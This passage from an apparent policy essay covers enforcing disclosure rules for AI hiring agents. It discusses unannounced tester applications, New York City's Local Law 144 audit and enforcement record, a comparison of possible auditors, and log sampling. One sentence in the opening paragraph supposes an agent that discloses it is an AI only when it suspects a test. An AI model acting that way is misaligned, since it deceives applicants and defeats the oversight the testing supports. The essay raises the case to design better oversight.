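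For real vacancies, employers could agree to a year in which testers may apply unannounced, much as shops accept mystery shoppers. The testers should withdraw before anyone draws up a shortlist, and the auditor should tell the employer afterwards which applications were false. A regulator may also have to test employers that haven't agreed, since those with the most to hide would refuse. That seems justified when records can't supply the evidence and the tester takes up no more time than an ordinary applicant. Frequent testing also helps because an agent that discloses only when it suspects a test, and can't tell testers from applicants, will have to disclose to many real applicants too.

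### New York City's experience

A notice rule may achieve little when the regulator mostly waits for complaints. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires notices and bias audits for some hiring software, is an example. In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found bias audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. On average, a student clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice.

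The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students didn't apply, to protect themselves from any consequences. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up email said it didn't apply to them. The study's term for the result is "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no notice can't tell whether the employer owed one. A year later, in November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of only 44 public audit reports.

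New York's state comptroller then audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors phoned the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

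The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had published bias audits, so the review didn't cover employers that hadn't. DLA Piper advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt work for a firm that offers AI audits, so both firms gain if employers worry about enforcement. The figures, however, come from the comptroller.

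The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it was poorly placed to see any because most test complaints had gone astray. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

Enforcement may be getting stronger. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But much of the work WilmerHale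 describes concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service, so applicants may not notice a difference soon.

A rule requiring AI recruiters to identify themselves could also lead to null compliance, because an outsider who hears no disclosure may not know whether the recruiter was an AI, and so whether the rule was broken. Legislators could prevent this by requiring employers to record which conversations an AI conducted and show the record to inspectors.

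### Who should do the checking

Those who know most about an agent tend to have the strongest reasons to want a good result.

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can test the model under any instruction, but may not see how each operator uses it | Low, since it sells the model |
| Operator | Has the instructions, the logs and the staff | Low, since it wants its vacancies filled |
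| Outside evaluator | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, or low if the client can block publication |
| Regulator | Can demand records, but may lack staff and expertise | High, though politicians set its budget |
| Union | Hears from members and can see their messages, but rarely reaches rejected applicants | High towards the employer, though it may be looking for faults |

An outside evaluator could check whether an agent discloses. New York City's Local Law 144 requires one for bias audits, but the employer hires the evaluator. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it.

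A contract for auditing disclosure should settle these matters in advance and let the evaluator publish the result, good or bad. The evaluator should also draw the sample of logs itself, because if the operator picks the 300 transcripts, finding no failures in them proves almost nothing. Auditing disclosure is easier than auditing bias in one respect, because the evaluator can check whether an agent identified itself by reading or listening to the conversation, without examining the model or collecting data on applicants' race and sex.

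The developer should still run the large test before release, since only the developer can retrain the model. It should also publish the results for common instructions such as "you are the store manager". If workers have a union, the union is best placed to find out what they understood. The regulator can then use its limited staff on employers for whom the published results, testers' reports and workers' accounts don't match.

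A small shop can't afford 4,500 simulated interviews or an outside evaluator. But if its agent interviews 20 people, the owner can read all 20 transcripts in an afternoon. She doesn't need a 95% bound, because she knows in which interviews the agent failed to say it was an AI, and she can phone those applicants before they accept the job.
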